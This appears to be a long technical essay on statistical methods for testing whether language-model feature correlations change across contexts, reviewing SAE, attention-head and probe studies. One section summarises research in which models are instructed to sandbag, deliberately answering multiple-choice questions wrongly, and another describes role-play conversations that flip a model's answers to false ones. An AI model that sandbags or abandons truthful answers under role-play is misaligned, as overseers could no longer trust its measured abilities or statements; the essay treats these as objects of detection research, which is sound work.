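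Template 10 in Qwen appears in news, encyclopedia articles and mathematics but almost never in code. This might indicate a correlation shift, assuming that the same ten templates were used for all four kinds of text, as the layout of the counts suggests. The template's neurons may remain active in code but no longer vary together. They may instead be nearly inactive there, which would be an average shift, and counting matches can't distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues write that networks may also be missing because larger models divide their functions more finely and a short text doesn't contain enough data for ten components to recover the templates. The near absence of matches in ChatGLM3-6B could therefore be a failure of estimation.

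In the same study, silencing the neurons in all ten GPT-2 networks, less than 2% of the model's neurons, reduced accuracy on a news-classification task from 0.86 to 0.56, whereas silencing a random 15% of neurons left it at 0.85. The neurons in these networks clearly matter, but perhaps not because they act together. The weights $a_{ik}$ tend to be largest for neurons with strong signals, and silencing a few such neurons might reduce accuracy as much regardless of which network they belong to. A better control would be to silence random neurons with equally strong signals.

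*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses these networks as a "functional network fingerprint" to detect whether one model is a copy or descendant of another. The method runs the same ten Wikipedia texts through both models and extracts 64 networks from each. At each token, it averages the activity of each network's main neurons. It then computes a rank correlation between every network in one model and every network in the other, and averages each of these 4,096 correlations over the ten texts. The highest average is the score. Llama-2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. The chat version scored 0.83 with a relative trained on a further 700 billion tokens, but only 0.30 and 0.21 with two models that other groups had trained from scratch on the same architecture.

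So at least one network can respond to the same text in much the same way after extensive retraining. Because the score is a maximum, the other 63 networks may have changed. The fingerprint also compares different models on the same text, rather than one model across contexts. Comparing contexts would require a different calculation, because a plain question and a role-play have no matching tokens. A researcher could keep each network's neurons fixed and correlate the networks with one another within each context.

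### How activations change along a text

Each moment in a brain scan occurs only once, so researchers use sliding windows. With a language model, they can look at the same position in thousands of texts. Lubana and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured three things.

They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. If $G_t$ is the table of cosine similarities between the activations at position $t$ in $M$ different texts, their estimate is

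$$U(t) = \frac{M^2 - M}{\lVert G_t \rVert_F^2 - M}$$

$U$ is one divided by the average squared cosine between activations from two different texts. If activations pointed equally in all directions of a $d$-dimensional space, the average squared cosine would be $1/d$ and $U$ would equal $d$. In both models, $U$ rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly flat when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. They interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts, because later tokens have more preceding context.

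The rise is good evidence of non-stationarity, but it doesn't show that correlations change, because the formula does not subtract the average activation. Suppose every activation consists of a component common to all texts and a remainder spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions. $U$ is about 11 if the common component accounts for 30% of the squared length, and about 90 if it accounts for 10%. A weakening common component could therefore produce a large rise even if the correlations among the remaining dimensions never changed.

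The second measurement was autocorrelation, the cosine similarity between the activation at one token and the activation 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In the models, it depended on the position in the text as well as the distance between the tokens, whereas in a stationary process it would depend only on the distance. Lubana and colleagues made the stationary comparison by replacing all the values at a given distance with their average, so it shows what a constant pattern would look like but not how much variation chance alone would produce.

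Finally, they measured how much of an activation lies within the space spanned by the activations before it. This projection produced the figure of up to 80% for 500 tokens of context. A little of that is expected from the number of directions alone. In Llama's residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions, any 500 directions would capture about 12% of the variance if it were spread evenly. More importantly, the projection doesn't test prediction, because it finds the best combination of earlier activations with the current one already known. When the researchers trained a module only to predict Gemma's activations from context, it explained 29% of the variance in stories, 33% in code and 40% in web text.

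Comparisons between contexts should match token positions. If role-play prompts are long and plain questions are short, some of the difference between them may come from position alone.

### Why a sparse autoencoder assumes independence

A standard SAE ignores this structure. Its loss over a text is a sum with one term per token, and Lubana and colleagues read this sum as a statement about probability. In this reading, minimising the loss means finding the most probable coefficients, given the activations and a prior, which is an assumption about which coefficients are likely before seeing the data. The reconstruction error corresponds to the fit with the data, and the sparsity penalty $S$ corresponds to the prior:

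$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp(-\lambda\, S(f_t))$$

The prior is a product of per-token probabilities, so it treats the tokens as independent. Every token has the same factor, so the expected number of active features does not depend on position.

With an L1 penalty, $S(f_t)$ is a sum over features, so the prior splits further into a separate factor for each feature on each token, and different features are also independent under it. With an L0 penalty or a fixed number of active features, the prior gives equal probability to all sets of active features of the same size, so no pair of features is more likely to be active together than any other.

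Under this prior, the loss doesn't reward consistency. A feature that fires on ten tokens in a row adds the same penalty as ten different features that each fire once at the same strength, and the penalty for two features is the same whether they fire together or apart. When several sets of features reconstruct an activation about equally well, the loss doesn't favour the set that was active on the previous token. The fitted features can still be correlated, as co-activation maps show.

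It is easy to confuse the two kinds of independence, because both concern correlations. For features $i$ and $j$ and a distance of $\tau$ tokens, let

$$C_{ij}(\tau) = \mathrm{corr}\big(f_i(t),\ f_j(t+\tau)\big)$$

| | Same token ($\tau = 0$) | Later token ($\tau > 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Same feature | Always 1 | Persistence |
| Different features | Co-activation | Carry-over from one feature to another |

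A correlation shift between features is a change in how different features correlate, either at the same token or across tokens, and most maps cover only the same-token case. Lubana and colleagues measured autocorrelation across tokens in whole activation vectors, which mixes persistence (a feature's correlation with its own later activity) with carry-over (its correlation with the later activity of other features). Every feature in a model could be persistent even if no two were related, so strong correlation across time is not evidence that features are correlated with one another. Conversely, two features could always fire together without either lasting beyond a single token.

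When feature activations persist from token to token, measurements of co-activation are less precise, because neighbouring tokens supply partly the same information. If each of two features has a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent tokens, and this decays exponentially with distance, then 10,000 tokens estimate the correlation between the features about as precisely as 1,050 independent tokens would.

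### Autoencoders that use earlier tokens

Lubana and colleagues proposed a Temporal SAE that drops the assumption for part of each activation. An attention layer first constructs a predictable part from the preceding tokens, and a standard sparse encoder then represents the remaining, novel part. The assumption applies only to the novel part, so the predictable part can remain similar from token to token.

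While Gemma processed short stories, the predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow changes in its activations. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs, which resembled the fast changes more closely (0.54). A co-activation map made with a standard SAE may therefore underrepresent the slowly changing information that defines a context.

A test on chat data partly supports this. On the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations, a two-dimensional plot of the predictable part clearly separated the user's text from the assistant's, while plots of standard SAE features did not. The separation shows that the predictable part differs on average between the two speakers, but not whether features relate to one another differently when the assistant is speaking, or whether any features change meaning during a conversation.

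The two groups disagree about the cost. Lubana and colleagues found that their SAE explained 79% of the variance in web text, the same as the best standard one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports 62% for the same design in Gemma-2-2B, against 73% for a standard SAE, with a budget of 20 active features per token. The attention layer also adds about a billion parameters. (The name can be confusing, because a different design is also called a Temporal SAE. It reserves some of its features for high-level content and trains them to stay similar on nearby tokens.)

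A Persistent SAE is much simpler, adding only one number per feature, the persistence $\lambda$. It replaces each feature's strength with the running average described earlier and reconstructs the activation from these averages. The sparsity limit applies only to new activations. In Pythia-160M, the median feature keeps about an eighth of its running average from one token to the next. A feature at the 95th percentile keeps 45%, which leaves less than 2% after five tokens. Features persist longer in larger models, with a median of 34% in Pythia-12B. If most features still seem to persist through a long passage, this must be largely because the language model keeps reactivating them.

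The experiments in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* also help distinguish a feature's persistence from its relations to other features. For each feature, the researchers found the eight others that fired within 16 tokens of it most often relative to chance. These groups often had a recognisable topic, such as sport, clinical studies or family. They then followed a passage of exam questions with new ones on either the same subject or a different one. A feature's partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, even 256 tokens into the new text. Randomly chosen features with similar activation rates and persistence showed no such difference.

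This comes close to comparing contexts, with each subject as a context. But the researchers determined the groups once, from a general collection of text, and then measured the partners' average activity, so the result is again a shift in average activity. Testing for a shift in correlations would mean finding each feature's partners separately for, say, law and physics questions, and checking whether they were the same.

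Another experiment tested carry-over directly by adding information from features active on earlier tokens to improve a standard SAE's reconstruction of each token. Each earlier feature could add its own direction and those of eight others. Reconstruction improved more when those eight were the features with the most similar directions than when they were features that tended to fire nearby. The features that fired nearby did only slightly better than random features with equally similar directions. For reconstruction, then, most of the useful information from earlier tokens lies along or close to the feature's own direction. Two features can often fire near each other but do little to predict each other's later activity.

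### Reasoning, repetition and noise in GPT-2

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) compares five conditions, each with 15 texts of 256 tokens generated by GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019. In the first condition, the prompts asked for multi-step reasoning, and in the second, for the repetition of a word or phrase. The third used the reasoning prompts with a very high sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. The last two used the reasoning prompts with a damaged model. One damaged model lacked most of the attention heads in its last four layers, and the other had noise added to the weights in those layers.

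The researchers recorded 128 channels, the individual numbers that make up the activations, from four layers. They rescaled each channel to the same mean and variance, which removes average shifts in single channels, and combined two measures from brain research into an index. The Hurst exponent describes how the fluctuations of a channel grow with the length of the window. It is 0.5 for a signal without memory and higher for a persistent one. The index rewards values near 0.7, which are typical of people who are awake. The other measure, metastability, concerns how the channels move together. If $\theta_k(t)$ is the phase of channel $k$ in its slow cycles of about 7 to 20 tokens, then

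$$R(t) = \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_k(t)} \right|$$

is 1 when all channels rise and fall in step and close to 0 when their phases are unrelated. Metastability is the standard deviation of $R$ over the text.

| Condition | Hurst exponent | Metastability | Index (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.41 ± 0.08 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.58 ± 0.10 |
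| High temperature | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.19 ± 0.06 |
| Heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.17 ± 0.09 |
| Noise in the weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |

Ugail and Howard conclude that the index reliably distinguishes functional regimes. I doubt that we can learn anything from it about coordination between channels. For $N$ channels with unrelated random phases, the standard deviation of $R$ is about $0.463/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.041 for 128 channels. The index is at or just below this value in all five conditions, so the results look like what one would get without any coordination. The study has no null model for metastability.

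The reported statistics are also inconsistent. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant difference is between the reasoning prompts and high temperature. Yet in the table, the reasoning prompts differ more from repetition (by about eight standard errors of the difference) than from high temperature (about six). The reported $F$ value for the overall test is 3.75, but the means and standard errors in the table imply a value of about 22.

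Even if the differences are real, their cause is unclear, because the conditions vary the prompt, the sampling temperature and the model itself, all of which change the text the model writes. A text that repeats "hello" produces repetitive activations whether or not the model is in any special regime. The damage can only have acted through the text, because the recorded layers come before the damaged ones. In the two earliest recorded layers, the model with missing heads actually scored higher than the intact one, at 0.44 against 0.20. A simple check would be to compute the index from the token embeddings alone, before the model has used any context. If the conditions differed just as much there, the index would be measuring the text.

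## Testing whether two contexts differ

News and code differ in topic, wording and often length, as do reasoning and repetition, so a difference in their feature correlations could come from any of these. To isolate the effect of a framing, a researcher has to change the framing and as little else as possible. Even two correlation matrices from the same context differ by chance, so the researcher also needs to know how much the matrices would differ if the framing had no effect.

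### Matching the prompts

A good starting point is to put the same requests into both contexts. For example, a researcher could place each of 1,000 questions, some harmful and some harmless, after a plain introduction and after a role-play introduction with the same number of tokens. If the researcher records features only on the question's tokens, the words and their positions are identical and only the earlier text differs. Matching positions also avoids the drift along a text that Lubana and colleagues measured. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this kind of strict matching in a test of grammatical agreement. It builds prompts from ten sentence templates and keeps examples of equal token length with corresponding words at the same positions.

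The prompts in the two contexts also have to match in layout. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares SAE features in a small Gemma model between prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use. Most of the features with the largest differences responded to formatting, and one of them fired on question-and-answer scaffolding. If only one context contains such scaffolding, features that respond to it can appear to form a new correlated group there.

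A test needs several differently worded introductions for each context. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of a test framing and a deployment framing, and computed the direction in activation space that separates the two framings in each combination. Directions computed from different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when the combination was the same, while directions from different combinations had a cosine of 0.37. Noël studied average activations, but correlations could depend on the wording just as much. A study with 10,000 requests and one role-play introduction may therefore measure the effect of that introduction precisely but provide little evidence about role-play in general.

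The effect of paraphrasing a task is also a useful baseline. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) counts a gap between two framings only if it exceeds that effect. It also includes a neutral framing, because you can't tell from a gap between two contexts which of them departs from normal.

### Preparing the activations

An SAE shared by both contexts may still fit one better than the other. If it reconstructs 80% of the variance in plain questions but only 60% in role-play, the role-play matrix leaves out more of the model's activity, and a correlation may be missing there because the SAE fails to capture one of the features. The reconstruction error should therefore be similar in both contexts.

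The next step is to subtract each feature's average at each token position, separately in each context, as in the flexible correction for brain scans. This doesn't remove the effect of activation rates on phi, so a simple check is whether the difference remains among pairs of features whose activation rates are about the same in both contexts.

The unit of analysis should be the whole prompt, because neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information. A researcher can reduce each feature to one value per prompt, such as its average strength on the question. Resampling works best when it draws whole requests and keeps the two versions of each together.

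### One pair of features

The classic test for a difference between two correlations is Fisher's *z* test. The sampling error of a correlation $r$ shrinks as $r$ approaches 1 or −1, so the test first converts it to a scale on which the error is nearly constant:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad T = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_1-3} + \dfrac{1}{n_2-3}}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of independent prompts in the two contexts. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if $T$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

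Suppose the correlation between two features is 0.30 in plain questions and 0.40 in role-play. The *z* values are 0.310 and 0.424, a difference of 0.114. With 600 prompts per context, the standard error is 0.058, so $T$ is 1.97, just above the 1.96 cutoff.

That calculation assumes the researcher chose the pair in advance. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce nearly 7 million false positives even if no correlation had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so $T$ must exceed about 6.3, which requires about 6,000 prompts per context.

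These sample sizes only bring the expected difference up to the threshold. In any one experiment the observed difference is as likely to fall short as to pass, so a reasonable chance of detection takes more prompts:

| Prompts per context to tell 0.30 from 0.40 | Just reaching the threshold | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 600 | 1,200 |
| All 134 million pairs | 6,000 | 7,800 |

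With 400 prompts per context, a correlation of 0.30 would have to rise to about 0.64 to reach the corrected threshold.

Fisher's test assumes that the values follow a bell curve and that the two samples are independent. Using the same requests in both contexts breaks the second assumption, but this usually just makes the test conservative, because the errors in the two estimates tend to be in the same direction. Sparse activations are a much bigger problem. Suppose two features are each active on 100 of 100,000 tokens in both contexts, and are active together on 30 tokens in the first context and 40 in the second. Phi is then 0.30 in the first context and 0.40 in the second. If we treat every token as independent, the difference is 25 standard errors by Fisher's formula. But the comparison depends on counts of only 30 and 40, and after allowing for the random variation in such small counts,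 the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors.

A permutation test avoids the bell-curve assumption by using the data to find out what chance produces:

1. Subtract each feature's average in each context and divide by its standard deviation there.
2. Compute the difference between the two contexts' correlations for every pair of features.
3. For each request, toss a coin and, on heads, swap the labels of its two versions.
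4. Recompute all the differences and record the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. A real difference is significant if it is larger than 95% of the recorded maxima.

Using the maximum corrects for all the pairs at once. Testing each pair separately at the Bonferroni level would take nearly 3 billion permutations, because the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is about one divided by the number of permutations. However, rare features have noisy correlations and may produce most of the maxima, which would hide real changes between common features. Dividing each pair's difference by its standard deviation across the permutations reduces this problem.

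The swapped data are what we would expect if the framing had no effect at all. The test can therefore give a significant result even when phi changes only because role-play doubles how often two features fire, so the researcher still has to check the activation rates.

### Too many pairs and too few coincidences

Two independent features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens are both active on about one token in a million. In 100,000 tokens of role-play, the expected number of coincidences is 0.1. About a tenth of such pairs will coincide at least once by chance, and a single coincidence gives a PMI of 3.3 bits. If all 16,384 features were this rare and independent, about 13 million pairs would look related.

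One remedy is to screen out most features or pairs before the main analysis. Winnicki and colleagues removed features unrelated to their subject before linking the rest. *Sure Screening for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2014) proposes keeping two features as possible neighbours only if their sample correlation exceeds a threshold. Screening down to 500 features discards 97% of the dictionary and leaves 124,750 pairs, but it reduces the 6,000 prompts in the example only to about 3,900. The greater benefit is that the remaining features can be common enough to give usable counts.

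Screening can also introduce errors. If a researcher selects the pairs with the highest correlations in role-play, then uses the same prompts to test whether those correlations differ between contexts, chance will have inflated many of them. Screening on pooled data can miss a pair whose correlation is 0.3 in one context and −0.3 in the other. It is safer to screen each context on separate prompts and keep any pair that passes in either. Final confirmation requires prompts not used in selection. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses different templates and words for feature selection, testing and confirmation, which is stricter than randomly splitting one set of similar prompts.

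Grouping features also reduces the number of tests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) clusters SAE features of prompts and of responses in preference data, where each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. It tests whether the chosen response shifts towards one cluster when the prompt strongly expresses another. Fifty groups give only 1,225 pairs, and the example would need about 2,600 prompts. A group's total activity is also rarely zero. But opposite changes within a group can cancel out, and the groups must have the same members in both contexts.

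Another option is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported results, instead of the chance of having any. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) does this for single SAE features that were active when a model generated content with or without a warning, and 11 of 47 candidates passed at a 10% rate. Testing pairs is harder because many pairs share a feature, which makes their errors related, and the usual procedure is guaranteed only under some kinds of dependence. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* applies a procedure called e-BH to ablation tests of single features. This procedure remains valid under any dependence, so its guarantee would also hold for pairs.

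A single test of overall similarity is enough to tell whether the matrices differ at all, but the similarity needs a reference point. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which compares correlations among survey answers from people and from language models, sets a floor by shuffling the answers and a ceiling by splitting the human data in half. For features, if the matrices from two halves of the plain questions correlate at only 0.80, a correlation of 0.78 between the plain-question and role-play matrices is not evidence of a large change.

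### Estimating the difference between networks

A changed correlation may come from a third feature, so some researchers compare networks of partial correlations instead. With thousands of features, a common way to estimate such a network is nodewise LASSO, introduced in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*. It predicts each feature $i$ from the others:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{2n}\Big\lVert f_i - \sum_{j \ne i}\beta_{ij} f_j \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} |\beta_{ij}|$$

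The penalty $\lambda$ sets most of the coefficients $\beta_{ij}$ to zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients are linked to feature $i$ as its neighbours. In multivariate normal data, a missing link means that two features are independent given all the others. SAE features are far from normally distributed, so a link between them means only that one feature helps to predict the other linearly.

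Building one correlation network per context and listing the links that appear in only one can suggest differences that don't exist. Suppose each weak link has a 50% chance of being detected in any given sample. If a researcher draws two samples from the same context, about half of the weak links in the first network will be missing from the second.

A better approach is to estimate the difference itself. Let $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ be the covariance matrices in the two contexts, $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ their inverses, and $\Delta = \Theta_2 - \Theta_1$. Because each matrix multiplied by its inverse gives the identity matrix,

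$$\Sigma_1\, \Delta\, \Sigma_2 = \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2$$

An algorithm can look for the $\Delta$ with the smallest entries, most of them zero, that nearly satisfies this equation. The difference between the two networks has to be sparse, but the networks themselves don't. This suits language models if a framing leaves most relations between features unchanged. The number of unknowns still grows with the square of the number of features, so screening has to come first.

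Comparing inverse matrices can also separate some causes that produce the same change in correlation. In the earlier example, the refusal feature R was $sH + e$, and its correlation with H could fall from 0.80 to 0.16 for any of three reasons. The entry of $\Theta$ for H and R is $-s/\mathrm{Var}(e)$, which is −2.2 in plain questions. It stays at −2.2 in stories where H hardly varies, but moves to −0.28 if the gate nearly closes and to −0.03 if other influences on R grow. So $\Delta$ is zero for this pair when only the variance of H has changed, but a nonzero $\Delta$ doesn't show whether R responds less to H or other influences on R have grown. This advantage disappears if the researcher first rescales every feature to the same variance in both contexts.

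*Inference of Dynamic Graph Changes for Functional Connectome* (2020) presents a test for such differences, developed to detect sudden changes in brain networks. It estimates $\Theta$ just before and just after each moment, corrects for the penalty's shrinkage, and divides each entry's change by its estimated standard deviation. A bootstrap then sets a single threshold for the largest change across all links and moments. For language models, the test would compare the two contexts instead of the periods before and after a moment, and the bootstrap would resample whole requests.

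### Graphs from two corpora

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at ICML in 2026, applies nodewise LASSO to SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The method first screens for pairs of features that are active together, then fits the regressions and compares the links with those found in randomised data. It produces one graph for FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and another for WMDP-bio, the biology part of a collection about hazardous knowledge. The graphs were sparse, stable under resampling and divided into modules, and many neighbouring features had related meanings. The two graphs shared some structure, and some was specific to one corpus. Neither the angles between the features' directions nor their raw correlations explained the graphs well.

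A forum post on the same method gives counts for one SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B, using text from FineWeb. The pipeline ran 30 times on random samples. Each run had a counterpart in which every feature's values were shuffled separately, which destroys all relations between features.

| Runs in which a link appeared | Links in real data | Links expected from shuffled data |
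|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

About 96% of the links found in at least one run could be due to chance, compared with 3.5% of those found at least twice. The 302 most stable links joined 227 features, including one group for possessive pronouns, another for forms of "to be", and many tiny groups of near-duplicates. The most stable links therefore seem to reflect grammar and redundancy in the dictionary more than anything likely to depend on framing.

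Shuffling feature activations tests whether features are related at all, not whether their relation differs between two corpora. Testing for a difference requires shuffling the corpus labels, or at least building two graphs from separate halves of FineWeb to show how many links would appear "specific" by chance.

Even a reliable difference between FineWeb and WMDP-bio would not be evidence about framing, because the two corpora differ in topic, vocabulary and style. Features for pathogens, for example, are probably active too rarely in general web text to have any links in the FineWeb graph. A model's graphs for the two corpora could be quite different even if its features are correlated in the same way whether a biology question comes from a student, a fictional villain or an examiner.

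### Separating activity from co-activation

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs from different random starting points on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model of children's stories. They measured how hard it was to match the units of one SAE with those of another, based on how active each unit is and how strongly units from the two SAEs co-activate. This difficulty was 2.6% higher for stories about family than for stories about animals. They divided this difference into a part due to activity and a part due to co-activation.

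To measure how much activity and co-activation each contributed to the difference, the researchers recalculated the cost with the activity from one topic and the co-activation from the other, and averaged over both orders of replacement. Activity accounted for 64% of the difference and co-activation for 36%. The intervals for both contributions, based on variation between whole documents, excluded zero.

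The 36% is an imperfect measure of a correlation shift. The co-activating units belong to different SAEs, so the result concerns how well two dictionaries correspond rather than how features within one dictionary relate. The measure also doesn't subtract the units' averages, so a shift in those averages can affect it. With ten SAEs for each of three larger models, the interval for the total difference included zero. For one of these models, GPT-2, the two parts of the difference partly cancelled in an analysis with five SAEs, so a small total can hide larger changes. In artificial data, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value much less than 95% of the time when a few rare documents had a large effect. Rare features could cause the same problem in real comparisons.

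### The same questions under honest and sandbagging instructions

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the design above. It studies sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Four open models answered the same 400 multiple-choice questions under two instructions, one to answer correctly and one that gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. The units were attention heads, not SAE features.

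The researchers recorded each head's output at the last token before the answer and subtracted its average over the questions. Because each output is a vector, they reduced it to its main directions and found combinations of these directions that correlated as strongly as possible between two heads. They combined the resulting correlations $\rho_r$ into one score per pair:

$$S_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_r \log(1-\rho_r^2)$$

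In each condition, they kept the 25% of pairs with the highest scores as links. They had already sorted the heads into communities using honest answers to a different set of 400 questions, and they now counted each head's links within its own community, as a share of all the links it could have. The averages, with communities from the Louvain algorithm, were:

| Model | Honest | Honest, reworded | Sandbagging |
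|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 7.02% | 6.87% | 5.94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.15% | 5.07% | 4.74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.79% | 5.79% | 5.10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.44% | 6.53% | 5.93% |

The average fell in all 16 comparisons (four community algorithms on each of four models), by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest instruction changed the average by at most 0.24 points. In Mistral and Qwen, the researchers also tried a teacher persona, a practice-quiz introduction, and instructions to reason carefully, answer at random or refuse. None of these changed the average by more than 0.21 points.

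This is good evidence that a framing can change how parts of a model vary together. The questions and weights were the same in both conditions, and subtracting the averages rules out a simple shift in them as the explanation. The 16 comparisons are not fully independent, since the four algorithms work on the same data for each model. The study compared the drop with the effect of rewording instead of using a significance test, but it would be easy to add a permutation test that swaps the two conditions on randomly chosen questions. Only the honest instruction was reworded, so rewording the sandbagging one would also help.

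Both networks have the same number of links by construction, so each link lost within a community reappears between communities. The drop in the share of links inside communities, from 28% to 24% in Mistral, therefore does not mean that the heads became less correlated overall. Because the communities came from honest answers, almost any large reorganisation would fit them less well. Regrouping the heads by their sandbagging activity and repeating the comparison would show whether sandbagging weakens the community structure or just forms different communities.

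A shared source of variation could also explain part of the drop. Under the honest instruction, many heads may encode the correct option, and they would correlate because that option varies from question to question. If a sandbagging model's answers vary differently, those correlations would change even if every head responded to its inputs as before. The random-answer instruction partly controls for this.

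The affected heads matter for behaviour. When Niyigaba and colleagues removed the outputs of heads that had lost the most links within their communities, Mistral's accuracy under the sandbagging instruction rose from 24% to 53%. Removing random heads left it at about 22%. The other controls matched heads by layer or by number of links, but not by how much their average output had changed, so removing heads with a large average shift might have had the same effect.

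Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, compared matched prompts by intervening on the network instead of measuring correlations. Each prompt listed the same facts about which of three points were connected. One instruction asked whether there was a path from A through B to C, and the other asked whether A connected directly to C. The researchers shifted the output of one attention head by a fixed amount and measured the response later in the network. In the small model Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing only the instruction raised an early head's influence on a late one from 0.011 to 0.024. The pattern of influence also changed in four larger models, for which they calculated uncertainty by resampling whole groups of prompts that used the same names for the points.

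These measurements correspond to the slopes in $J_c$, so they are more direct evidence of gating than any correlation. For each model, they cover three selected heads and one later point in the residual stream, with one direction at each site. They don't show whether the correlations between the same heads also changed, because a head's influence can double without much effect on a correlation if the head hardly varies across the prompts.

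## Role-play and long conversations

In a role-play or long conversation, earlier text can change how a language model answers a question. To study what changes inside the model, researchers usually fit a direction in one context and track it in another. This method can detect an average shift or a change in what the direction means, but it provides much less evidence about correlations between features because it tracks one direction at a time.

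### A direction for factual answers

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with the chat version of Gemma 3 27B and looked for a direction that separates factual answers from false ones. They used yes/no questions for which "Yes" was correct about as often as "No", so that the direction couldn't just track the word. To get this balance, they had a language model write questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, and they filtered the results by hand. Some questions were generic, covering basic science or the model's identity. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

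The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. Every question therefore supplied one factual and one false answer, whichever of them Gemma would have chosen. They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions. For an activation $h$ it computes a score $\phi = w^\top h + b$, which is high for answers that it classifies as factual. To follow this score through a conversation, they used a margin:

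$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q}\big[\phi(q, a_q^{+}) - \phi(q, a_q^{-})\big]$$

Here $a_q^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q$ and $a_q^{-}$ is the false one. The margin is positive if factual answers score higher than false ones and negative if they score lower.

If a conversation moves all the activations by the same vector $u$, both answers to a question gain $w^\top u$, so the margin stays the same. Let $y$ be 1 for factual answers and −1 for false ones. With $n$ questions, the covariance between $\phi$ and $y$ is the margin divided by $2n$, so a negative margin means that the direction has become negatively correlated with truth. This is a correlation between a feature and a label that the researchers supplied, not between two features inside the model.

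A warm-up experiment showed that such a direction can track something other than truth. A direction fitted on questions with no earlier text cleanly separated factual from false answers to new questions. The researchers then added a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model answers two questions wrongly. The margin between factual and false answers became negative, as did the margin for a similar direction fitted to ethical and unethical answers. Perhaps the factuality direction had tracked the answer expected of the model, which is normally the true one. For the main experiments, the researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, with the answers still labelled by whether they were true.

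### Reversals during a conversation

Even with this control, the direction reversed in two conversations. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed both as if it had.

The margin for generic questions stayed positive and roughly stable. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

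| Share of correct answers | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness questions | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakra questions | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra result is clearer, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness. The question sets may also have been small, because the percentages could have come from as few as 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras.

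Further tests showed when the reversal happens:

- Repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies gave similar results, so it makes little difference who wrote the text.
- When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking.
- At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. This undid part of the reversal.
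- A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margin very little. A story about a language model gaining consciousness had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations.
- The 12B model showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B model changed little.

These results show that the direction changes meaning, since a high score goes with true answers in one context and false answers in another. They do not show a correlation shift, because Lampinen and colleagues used no SAE and did not correlate the direction with any other feature. For example, the correlation between the factuality and ethics scores could stay the same even if both directions reversed.

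### Truth or the expected answer

Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, and prefer this explanation to a change in the model's beliefs. The alternating margin and the small effect of stories, where the pretence is explicit, both support their view.

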